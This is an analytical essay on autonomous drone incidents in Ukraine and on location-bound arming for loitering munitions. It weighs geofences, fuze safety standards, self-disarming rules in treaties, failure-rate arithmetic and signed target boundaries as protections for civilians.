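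Kokhanovskyy is the only source for the story. Ukraine's defence ministry did not comment, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes official confirmation as unlikely, because Ukraine prohibits AI from making the final decision to attack. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in a reputation for advanced AI, and said he would love to work without the prohibition. But he claimed only a few casualties from a single test, and did so at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy in London, which the claim is unlikely to have helped. A test of some kind probably took place, but the details are less certain. For example, SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but in mid-2024 Russia was the side attacking around Chasiv Yar.

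None of these accounts explains what kept the drones in their area. They may have had a stored boundary, a search pattern with fixed turning points, a timer, or only a limited battery. A limited battery is a poor way to confine a drone, because one that has flown out for ten minutes and has ten minutes of charge left can fly all the way back, and "everything it sees" could then include the crew that launched it. If it can cover five kilometres on its remaining charge, it can reach any point in a circle of about 79 square kilometres.

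The survey flights also could not show whether the drones stayed inside the area. If a different drone killed each soldier and another hit the truck, seven drones are unaccounted for. They may have crashed without finding a target, or attacked something outside the area, where the pilots of the survey drones had no reason to look. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons like these can leave so few logs and so little video that investigators struggle to establish whether an attack was lawful.

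The reported casualties were all military, as expected at a front line where most of the people in view are soldiers. Choosing such an area largely determines who is attacked. But software that attacks everything it finds would also attack a wounded soldier, a medic or a resident who had refused to leave, all of whom the law protects.

Kokhanovskyy said Ukraine never used the mode more widely. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) mentions an academic who concluded the test must have shown that drones are more effective with humans involved. Ukraine's prohibition could also explain this. Officials at the same event indicated that the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax it.

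### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small drone that resembles a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in the southeastern city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the drone's operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. According to Ukrainian officials and drone experts, once it was close, its software selected the exact target, most likely the propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone never reached them. The Insider reports that it failed to get round a building near the station and hit a wall.

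Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence that no pilot was involved. The Molniya drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. Ukrainian officials said the memory of the computer used in the attack was unencrypted. It held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of objects it had been trained to attack.

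The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence against a pilot on a radio link. Some drones instead trail an optical fibre back to the pilot, but investigators would expect to find the spool in the wreckage. A drone can also fly to preset coordinates without selecting a target, but the list of target types in the code is the best evidence against that explanation.

Only Ukrainian officials have described that code. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. But the computer is an inexpensive civilian product that Russia has also put in other weapons, so its presence shows only that a drone could have run target-selection software. Meduza points out that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Russia has not acknowledged the attack, according to Gizmodo's *Fully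 AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. The evidence is therefore strong that Russia was testing Molniya drones that select their own targets, but somewhat weaker that the one in this attack did so.

Other evidence makes the Ukrainian account more plausible. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian analysis which found that another Russian drone, the V2U, also lacked the parts for operator control but had enough computing power to recognise objects and make decisions. According to Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine has also been testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets. Future cases may be harder to prove, because Russia need only encrypt a drone's memory to stop investigators from reading its code.

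A perfect geofence would probably not have saved the three people. The drone came down close to the place its operators had chosen, so any boundary with a reasonable margin around the station would have included the wall. A boundary that excluded a neighbouring building would have worked only if the drone had a position accurate to within a few metres and much more room to turn than a fixed-wing aircraft has beside a petrol station.

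A direct hit on the tanks would have been unlawful unless the station was serving a military purpose, because a petrol station that serves the public is a civilian object. Exploding propane could also have killed more people. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been testing the drones on pumps and propane tanks, as well as on military recruitment centres. The software failed to steer round a building, but the people who chose the place and the type of target had already made a more serious mistake or committed a crime.

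Kramer also reports that some experts think armies should eventually be required to put AI in their weapons, because an artillery shell hits whatever is below it, while a weapon with a camera could save lives by aborting its strike if, for instance, a bus pulled up beside a tank. The weapon can do this only if its designers have trained it to recognise buses and programmed it to avoid them. The object types that officials described finding in the Molniya's code were targets. None of the published findings suggests that the drone could have recognised a person beside the tanks and aborted its attack.

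### Drones that lost their way over Kyiv

Russia attacked Kyiv with jet-powered drones on 2 December 2026. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reported nine deaths and 29 drones over the city and its suburbs. The drones damaged four apartment buildings, the National Opera House, the German embassy and other places.

That day Serhii Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser, explained on social media why the damage was so scattered. One Ukrainian system stops drones over Kyiv from using GPS to reach their targets, and another disrupts the radio links operators use to steer them. As a result, Beskrestnov wrote, autonomous guidance was sending the drones into the city practically "at random", as translated in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. He added that electronic warfare cannot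 bring down a Shahed or direct it to a chosen area.

According to Beskrestnov, a Shahed that has lost its guidance normally searches for a target until it runs out of fuel, but on 2 December Russia used a different routine. Channel 24 describes this routine as letting the drone attack practically at random. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, takes this to mean that the drones strike wherever they are, while The New Voice of Ukraine describes them as selecting targets with their onboard systems. A drone that attacks the first object its software accepts makes some selection, however poor, whereas one that dives on the spot ignores what is below it.

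In earlier comments, Beskrestnov described how the selective kind can work. An operator can give an AI-guided drone a direction and the appearance of a warehouse, and it will attack the first one it sees, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*. This instruction sets no boundary. Suppose the intended warehouse is 20 kilometres away, the camera covers a strip 500 metres wide, and similar buildings stand at random, on average one for every 10 square kilometres. The strip covers 10 square kilometres, so the drone would pass one other warehouse on average, and the probability of passing none is e^(−1), or about 37 per cent. Even with perfect recognition, it would attack the wrong building about 63 per cent of the time. If it began searching only in the last two kilometres, that figure would fall to about 10 per cent.

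This account of the Kyiv attack comes from one side, from an official explaining why Ukraine's defences had not protected its capital. Beskrestnov presented the jamming as a success and stressed that Ukraine depends on its partners for effective anti-drone missiles. He may well be right, but his evidence was the pattern of damage, not code from a recovered drone.

The pattern has other possible explanations. Yurii Ihnat, the air force's spokesman, reported both direct hits and falling debris, according to the Ukrainian outlet Focus, and debris from a drone that has been shot down can land away from its target. Russia may also have aimed some of the drones at the city centre. Ihnat said the drones resembled the Geran-5. Some Geran-5s can navigate by matching images of the ground, so losing GPS would not necessarily have stopped these drones from finding their way. Perhaps they lacked that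 system, or it did not work in the dark. The attack was heaviest between 13:00 and 18:00, and the sun sets in Kyiv at about 16:00 in early December.

If Beskrestnov is right, Russia chose to have drones attack when they lose their position instead of going inert. Jamming a drone that goes inert protects people on the ground from everything but the crash. Jamming one that attacks anyway only moves the explosion away from Russia's chosen target, so a city that jams these drones on their way to a power station may be diverting them into the surrounding flats. The normal routine, in which a drone searches until its fuel runs out, at least gives air defences more time to shoot it down.

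Russia has little incentive to make such a drone inert. It would lose the drone for nothing, while an explosion almost anywhere in Kyiv has some value to an army willing to kill civilians. An army attacking close to its own troops would have a much stronger reason to accept losing the drone.

### Staying inside the area and hitting a lawful target

Kyiv covers more than 800 square kilometres. If Russian planners had approved the whole city as the attack area, a geofence would not have prevented the strikes that damaged the opera house and the embassy, because both were inside it.

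Even a geofence that always keeps a weapon inside its set area does not ensure that the weapon attacks a lawful target. The drone in Zaporizhzhia reached the place its operators had set and killed three civilians. Conversely, a munition that follows a tank a kilometre past its boundary and destroys it has left its area but hit a military target. Whether a weapon attacks a lawful target depends on what its software recognises, what else is in the area and what the people there are doing at that moment.

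Suppose a district contains four military trucks and 96 civilian vehicles. The weapon's software accepts 95 per cent of military trucks and 5 per cent of civilian vehicles as targets. If it examines all 100 vehicles, it will accept on average 3.8 military trucks and 4.8 civilian vehicles. More than half of its targets will be civilian, even though the weapon never leaves the district.

Supporters of area limits can reply that a boundary also improves targeting if people draw it tightly around a place they are watching and approve attacks there only for a short time. Suppose the four trucks are parked in one corner of the district beside four civilian vehicles, and another 30 civilian vehicles drive through that corner every hour. With the same software, the average results are:

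| Approved area and time | Civilian vehicles examined | Military trucks accepted | Civilian vehicles accepted | Civilian share of targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole district, one moment | 96 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 56% |
| One corner, two hours | 64 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 46% |
| One corner, ten minutes | 9 | 3.8 | 0.45 | 11% |

The reply is largely right. In this example, halving the software's error rate for civilian vehicles would still leave them as 39 per cent of the targets across the whole district. Confining the same weapon to one corner for ten minutes would reduce that share to about 11 per cent, and a commander would still have to judge whether that risk was acceptable.

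The benefit depends on somebody watching the area and being willing to call off the attack. The area in Zaporizhzhia was only a petrol station, but its small size did not help because the operators had chosen a civilian place. Flight time matters too, because in the example above, five more civilian vehicles would have time to enter the corner during a ten-minute flight like the one near Bakhmut, before the search began.

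Small areas also require more accurate navigation. A 50-metre margin inside the boundary, to allow for position error, takes up about 2 per cent of a ten-kilometre square but 75 per cent of a 200-metre square. A 100-metre margin takes up all of the smaller square. Because jamming increases position error, it tends to make the smallest areas unusable first, and a commander who responds by enlarging them brings more civilians inside the boundary.

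## Making a weapon's arming depend on its location

A fuze, the device that sets off a warhead, keeps the warhead safe until it senses a genuine launch. With location-bound arming, it would also require evidence that the weapon is inside the approved area. Fuze engineers know how to build safety locks and estimate how often they fail, but most of that work protects the weapon's own crew from accidents, whereas a location lock has to protect bystanders when an enemy may be interfering with it.

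### How a fuze keeps a warhead safe

Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on a single safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off by accident, according to the US Army briefing *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024). By the Second World War, designers had to make arming depend on two independent "environments", which are physical conditions the fuze can sense, such as the shock of firing or the spin of a shell in flight.

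The American rules are in a military standard, MIL-STD-1316. SAI Global's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023) lists revision F, from 2017, as the current edition. Integrated Publishing reproduces the main principle from the previous edition, the U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*. A fuze needs at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent unintended arming on its own. Different environments must release them, and at least one feature must respond to something that happens only after the weapon has begun to move. A shell that falls off a lorry may receive a shock like that of firing, but it does not spin, so a lock that only spin can release stays shut.

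The fuze must also delay arming until the weapon is a safe distance from its crew, and nobody may be able to arm an assembled fuze by hand. The standard sets a maximum failure rate for each stage:

| Stage | Highest permitted rate of wrongful arming |
|---|---|
| Before anyone starts the arming sequence | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before the weapon leaves its launch tube | 1 in 10,000 |
| Before it reaches a safe distance from the crew | 1 in 1,000 |

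The safe distance is the distance at which the crew that fired the weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit by a fragment with a 50% chance of breaking bare skin. This definition comes from *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board (AFSRB)*, a 2011 briefing by Janow, the board's chairman.

The maximum rates apply only up to that distance, or until friendly forces no longer need protection, so a munition can meet all of them and still arm over the wrong village half an hour later.

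### Location as one more condition

A fuze that also checked location would arm only when four conditions held together:

launch sensed AND safe distance reached AND inside the area AND within the time window

Adding a location condition cannot make the fuze more likely to arm by mistake if it does not change the other locks. It does make the fuze more likely to stay unarmed when it should arm. If the launch locks open correctly on 98 per cent of genuine flights and the location lock on 95 per cent, about 93 per cent of munitions arm when they should.

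Location should be an extra condition for arming, and should not replace one of the launch locks. Under the standard, designers should avoid relying on environments that a fuze may meet before launch. A lock that depended on location could open while a crew was still unloading munitions from a lorry parked inside the approved area.

A computed position also does not fit easily into the fuze rules. Janow prefers safety features that respond to environments over ones that respond to events inside the munition, and lists a "good guidance" signal as an example of the latter. A signal from the navigation computer that the weapon is inside its box is similar. Lalbahadur (2018), in *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I*, describes a proposed fuze that relies on the guidance processor to confirm launch acceleration, and asks why this is not valid. One of the answer choices is that the fuze does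 not sense the acceleration directly.

*New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) describes a draft of the standard's current edition that would require designers to isolate safety features from the munition's other processes. Any component they could not isolate would count as part of the fuze and have to meet the same standard. For a location lock, that could include the satellite receiver, the stored map and the navigation software. In the 2011 briefing, Janow called certifying guidance logic "expensive and cumbersome", which may be a serious obstacle for a munition that an army buys by the thousand.

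Redington describes an even stricter rule for software. When analysts estimate how often a fuze could arm by mistake, the Army's review board has them assume that software and microprocessor logic have a failure probability of around 100 per cent. The assumption saves them from tracing every path through complicated code, though they don't expect the software to fail every time, and it does no harm if the rest of the design meets the target anyway. A location check in software would get no credit under this rule. That is acceptable for launch safety, because the physical locks still hold, but once those locks have opened in flight, the location check may be the only thing stopping the munition from arming in the wrong place.

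The order in which the locks open also matters. Janow describes "command-arm" fuzes for shells that pass over friendly troops. These fuzes unlock when they sense the launch but arm only near the point where the shell is meant to burst. A location lock could likewise delay arming until the end of a loitering munition's flight. A munition that armed as soon as it entered the area could drift out again with a live warhead.

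### An artillery fuze that checks where it will land

At least one fielded weapon works in a similar way. The Precision Guidance Kit (PGK) is an American fuze that screws into an ordinary 155-millimetre artillery shell and steers it with small fins, using GPS. In Defense Media Network's *XM1156 Precision Guidance Kit Heads to Afghanistan*, an Army officer says that "about five seconds out" the fuze makes an "arm decision". If it calculates that the shell will land within 150 metres of the target, the shell will detonate; otherwise it falls without exploding. Another officer, in Stars and Stripes' *GPS-guided artillery shoot at Grafenwöhr draws international interest*, likens this to drawing a circle around the target.

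The Army sent the first PGKs to Afghanistan in 2013, and the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, has delivered more than 100,000 (Northrop Grumman, 2022). Location-bound arming is therefore practical on a large scale. In 2015 the Army put the price at just under $10,000 a fuze, compared with about $500 for a common conventional fuze.

The PGK checks where the shell is predicted to land rather than where it is, which addresses the problem of a munition arming just inside a boundary and landing just outside it. If the officer meant five seconds before impact, a loitering munition diving at 50 metres per second would cover 250 metres in that time, so it would need the same kind of prediction.

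The circle is also small, covering about 0.07 square kilometres, or roughly one part in 1,400 of a ten-kilometre square. A human has chosen the point at its centre, so the PGK checks that a shell is going where somebody aimed it and doesn't need to search a district for a target.

The same GPS signals steer the shell and determine whether it arms, so spoofing could in principle affect both together, as it can for a munition that navigates by its reported position. However, a shell has some protection that a drone lacks, because its fins make only small corrections and the howitzer's aim largely determines where it lands. Even without guidance, half of the shells fired at maximum range land within 267 metres of the target. A drone with an engine can follow a false position for as long as its fuel lasts.

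DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported that the PGK had a median miss of 10 metres and a reliability of 92.1 per cent in tests. Its summary gives no separate figure for how often stray shells stayed inert, which is needed to judge the risk to civilians outside the circle.

### Weapons that must become harmless

For more than a century, governments have required some weapons to disarm themselves. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines, an unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after whoever laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must do so when it misses.

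The rule on anchored mines is in effect a location limit. A mine that has broken loose has left the place where it was laid, and it can detect this from slack in its cable without measuring its position. The rule also lets an enemy disarm the mine by cutting its cable. The governments that agreed to the rule accepted this weakness to protect peaceful shipping.

The convention applies only if every country in a war has joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* finds that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907 and effectively leaves out modern mines that detonate without contact. But the article concludes that the convention influenced customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

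Amended Protocol II, a 1996 treaty on landmines, goes further and limits failure rates. Armies can scatter some mines from aircraft or artillery, but nobody can fence off a minefield whose exact position is uncertain. The treaty's technical annex requires that no more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered this way fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup called self-deactivation, in which an essential part, such as the battery, runs out for good. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

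If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can be quite crude. A self-destruct mechanism that fails in one mine in ten, combined with a backup that fails in one in 100, meets the required combined failure rate of one in 1,000. If an army scattered 1,000 mines, up to 100 could still be intact after a month, but three months later dead batteries would have disabled all but about one of them.

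Many governments did not think this was enough, and in 1997 an overwhelming majority chose to ban anti-personnel mines altogether, according to the ICRC. The later treaty banning cluster munitions exempts some weapons that carry fewer than ten bomblets, provided each bomblet aims at a single target and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation.

The ICRC also proposes self-destruction or neutralisation, with a backup, for autonomous weapons that their users cannot switch off, but it sets no failure rates. A time limit of a month was reasonable for a mine, which stays where it lands, but a loitering munition can leave its area in minutes.

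### When two checks fail together

Redington gives a simple reason for using two environments: a system is safer when more things have to go wrong at the same time. Suppose a munition outside its area makes two location checks, and each wrongly permits arming once in 1,000 flights. If the failures are independent, both checks fail together with a probability of:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or once in a million

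Janow's briefing on the draft standard defines a common cause failure as one in which a single cause, such as heat, makes two or more components fail. A simple way to allow for this is to suppose that a share β of each check's failures comes from causes that defeat both. If each check fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is:

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidence. With p at one in 1,000 and β at 5 per cent, shared causes contribute 5 in 100,000 and coincidence contributes less than 1 in a million. The total is about 50 times worse than with fully independent checks. The result is sensitive to β, and the 5 per cent is only an illustration:

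| Share of failures with a common cause | Both checks fail | Compared with independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | Same |
| 0.1% | About 1 in 500,000 | 2 times worse |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 | 11 times worse |
| 5% | About 1 in 20,000 | 51 times worse |
| 20% | About 1 in 5,000 | 200 times worse |

Shared causes of failure limit how much better sensors can help. If each check became ten times more reliable and β stayed at 5 per cent, the combined failure rate would fall by a factor of ten, whereas it would fall by a factor of 100 if the checks failed independently. Adding a third check exposed to the same shared cause would barely lower the rate.

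Adding sensors to a location check does not protect against an error in the boundary, because every sensor's position is compared with the same boundary. If someone mistypes a corner of the permitted area, the satellite receiver and the camera can both locate the munition correctly, and the check can still allow it to arm over a town.

Spoofing is another shared cause of failure whenever satellite fixes have been correcting the second source, as they do in most inertial systems. It should not be included in β with accidental causes such as heat and bad solder, because an enemy chooses when, where and which check to attack. If spoofing defeated both checks on one flight in 100, the failure rate would be at least one in 100, nearly 200 times the rate in the 5 per cent case.

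Failures caused by spoofing would also come in groups. If accidental failures occurred at a rate of 5 in 100,000, an army that sent 100 munitions outside their permitted area would have about a 0.5 per cent chance that even one would wrongly be allowed to arm. A spoofer on their route might cause dozens of such failures in an afternoon. A town under the shifted box could therefore face many armed munitions even if the average failure rate over the campaign were low.

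Janow's definition of independence covers the "failure or subversion" of a safety feature, and the fuze review board has required engineers to test a fuze with one of its locks missing. Reviewers of a loitering munition could usefully do the same by assuming that the position check has already failed and working out how far the munition could go.

### Limits that need no signal

A munition that flies for a time t at speed v cannot get further than vt from its launch point, whatever position it computes. The area it can reach is:

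area = π(vt)²

At 100 kilometres an hour, 30 minutes of flight confines a drone to a circle with a radius of 50 kilometres and an area of about 7,850 square kilometres. An approved area of 100 square kilometres would take up little more than 1 per cent of that. The reachable area grows with the square of the time:

| Time limit at 100 km/h | Furthest distance | Area within reach | Compared with an approved 100 km² |
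|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes 23 seconds | 5.6 km | 100 km² | Same |
| 10 minutes | 16.7 km | 870 km² | 9 times |
| 30 minutes | 50 km | 7,850 km² | 79 times |
| 60 minutes | 100 km | 31,400 km² | 314 times |

A time limit is therefore far too loose to replace a geofence, except for very short flights, but an enemy cannot extend it by feeding the munition a false position. The geofence confines the munition to 100 square kilometres when the position check works, and the timer still confines it to a circle of 7,850 square kilometres when the check fails. A steady wind of 10 metres per second would shift that circle 18 kilometres in half an hour, so a commander would need to consider people up to 68 kilometres away on the downwind side.

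A munition that runs out of fuel comes down, but if it has armed, it may explode where it lands. A timer that makes the warhead inert removes that danger, and it can run on the munition's own clock. The draft standard that Janow described in 2012 included a similar measure. It would require an electrically fired fuze to drain its firing energy after its operating lifetime ended, without relying on any single component to do so.

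The Hague Convention's one-hour limit was of the same kind. A loose mine in a two-knot current drifts less than four kilometres in an hour, while a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour can reach another country in that time. A short time limit also takes away much of a loitering munition's ability to wait, which is what an army buys it for. At 100 kilometres an hour, a munition able to search for two and a half hours, as the Harpy can, could reach any point in an area of about 196,000 square kilometres.

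Commanders have some control over the 7,850 square kilometres the munition could reach. They can launch it closer to the target with less fuel, or from a stretch of coast where half of that area is sea. These ordinary planning decisions work even if all its navigation equipment fails.

### Whether a weapon without a position should stay inert

A munition can fail in two ways when its position is unknown or unreliable. If it fails inert, the warhead stays safe until there is good evidence that the munition is inside the area. If it fails active, the warhead can arm unless there is good evidence that the munition is outside. NASA's Safeguard takes the first approach, keeping a drone on the ground until it has a valid position.

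The American Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, was designed to do both, depending on when it lost the signal. DOT&E's *Excalibur Family of Artillery Projectiles*, written while the shell was still in development, explains that the shell was expected to continue on inertial navigation and explode if jammers near the target cut off GPS late in the flight. If jamming prevented it from ever getting a GPS fix, it would fly unguided and land without detonating. The crew would plan for this by aiming the howitzer so that an unguided shell landed at a spot they had judged "safe to discard", though this would still leave an unexploded shell there.

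The strongest argument for keeping a weapon unarmed when it cannot confirm its location is that this protects bystanders, as the attack on Kyiv by jammed Russian drones suggests. Estonia's proposed kill switch would go further and destroy the stray drone.

The main argument against failing inert is that an enemy with a jammer can disarm the weapon. The PGK's circle gives a sense of the cost. If landing points scatter evenly around the target in a bell curve and half fall within a distance C, the share that fall within a distance R is:

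1 − 2^(−(R/C)²)

A fence that blocks almost no shells on a quiet day can block nearly all of them in a battle. With C at 50 metres, the accuracy that the Army required, a 150-metre circle blocks only about one shell in 500. With C at 267 metres, as for unguided shells at maximum range, it blocks about 80 per cent, even if the fuze can still calculate where each shell will land. If the fuze cannot calculate this and stays inert, the fence blocks every shell.

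Ukraine largely stopped using Excalibur shells after jamming made them unreliable, and the United States stopped supplying them. According to confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post, more than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but within months fewer than 10 per cent did. Kyiv Post reports that the assessments drew on nearly 3,000 shells. The later figure is less certain, because crews were firing fewer shells by then and many impacts were not observed. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said of another weapon that failed in Ukraine that soldiers will "try it three times and then they just throw it aside".

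The Post does not report how many of the shells that missed had stayed inert, or any tampering with their fail-safe. Ukraine could switch to other ammunition, but an army with nothing else to fire would have a stronger reason to disable the location lock. If the lock were only a software setting, the army could disable it with a single update.

Crews are not under the same pressure to disable launch locks, because doing so would risk their own lives. A location lock mostly protects people the crew will never meet. The PGK's lock also partly protects friendly troops, which probably explains some of its success. The officer who described its arm decision said the fail-safe "gives infantrymen the confidence to call in indirect fires on more occasions". Soldiers will accept a lock that sometimes blocks a shell if it also protects them from stray ones.

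One compromise would let the munition arm for a short time after its last trusted position fix, as Excalibur could, and then make it inert. Like a delay on a self-destruct mechanism, this would protect many strikes from brief jamming, but not from prolonged jamming or spoofing.

### Who may write the boundary

A location lock compares a position with a list of coordinates but cannot check where the list came from. A PGK shell will arm over whatever point the soldiers loaded into its fuze, and if that point is a hospital, a fuze that works perfectly makes the mistake more deadly. The list may also have no single human author. Vagal and colleagues note that people can create geofences using mapping tools and "human input and/or artificial intelligence", and the drone handles the resulting polygon the same way in either case.

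The fuze could reject any boundary not digitally signed by an officer with authority over that area, just as a drone that requires signed firmware rejects modified software. This would stop a crew without the signing key from enlarging its area, and would stop planning software from changing the boundary after the officer had signed it.

But a signature only proves that someone or something used the key. If the planning software can reach the key, it can sign its own boundaries. Keeping the key on a separate device that the officer has to operate by hand would prevent this. It would not prevent careless approval, because no lock can measure how carefully the officer checked a boundary. An officer who signs 40 boundaries in an hour has an average of 90 seconds for each, including the time it takes to find the place on a map.

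Limits inside the fuze could reduce the damage from a bad signature. A headquarters could have the fuze reject any area above a certain size, or any time window above a certain length, unless a second officer also signed. Neither the crew in the field nor the planning software could change these limits. They would stop a hurried staff from approving a whole province with one signature, but they would not detect a small area drawn in the wrong place.

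Changes after launch need a stricter rule, because an enemy or a faulty program could send a false boundary to any munition that accepts new ones by radio. A designer could make the munition accept a new area only if it lies entirely inside the old one. A forged or mistaken message could then block a strike but could never permit one that the original boundary ruled out. A commander who wanted a larger area would have to launch another munition, which is expensive but gives someone a reason to check the map again.

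### How the safeguards compare

The table assumes that the crew cannot change the timer, the fuze's software or the caps on area and time, and that only the responsible officer can use the signing key:

| Safeguard | Accident | Enemy | Operator | Planning software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch locks and arming delay | Strong near the crew; no help after launch | No help with false positions | Stop arming by hand, not use in the wrong place | No help |
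| Location check using satellites alone | Good, with a margin for error | Weak: jamming blocks it and spoofing shifts it | Weak if the crew can load its own boundary | No help with a bad boundary |
| Second, independent source of position | Catches many receiver faults | Good over recognisable ground | No help | No help |
| Timer that makes the warhead inert | Limits how far away a stray can explode | Same limit, even under spoofing | Limits the reach of a misused munition | Limits the reach of a bad plan |
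| Staying inert without a trusted fix | Good, but blocks some valid strikes | Protects bystanders from jamming, but lets the enemy block strikes; no help with undetected spoofing | Strong temptation to demand its removal | No help |
| Signed software | Catches corrupted files | Stops most tampering, not false signals | Stops casual tampering | Protects the check, not the boundary |
| Boundary signed by an officer, with caps on area and time | Catches some typing errors | Stops forged boundaries | Good against the crew; weak if the officer is at fault | Stops later changes; weak if the officer signs without looking |
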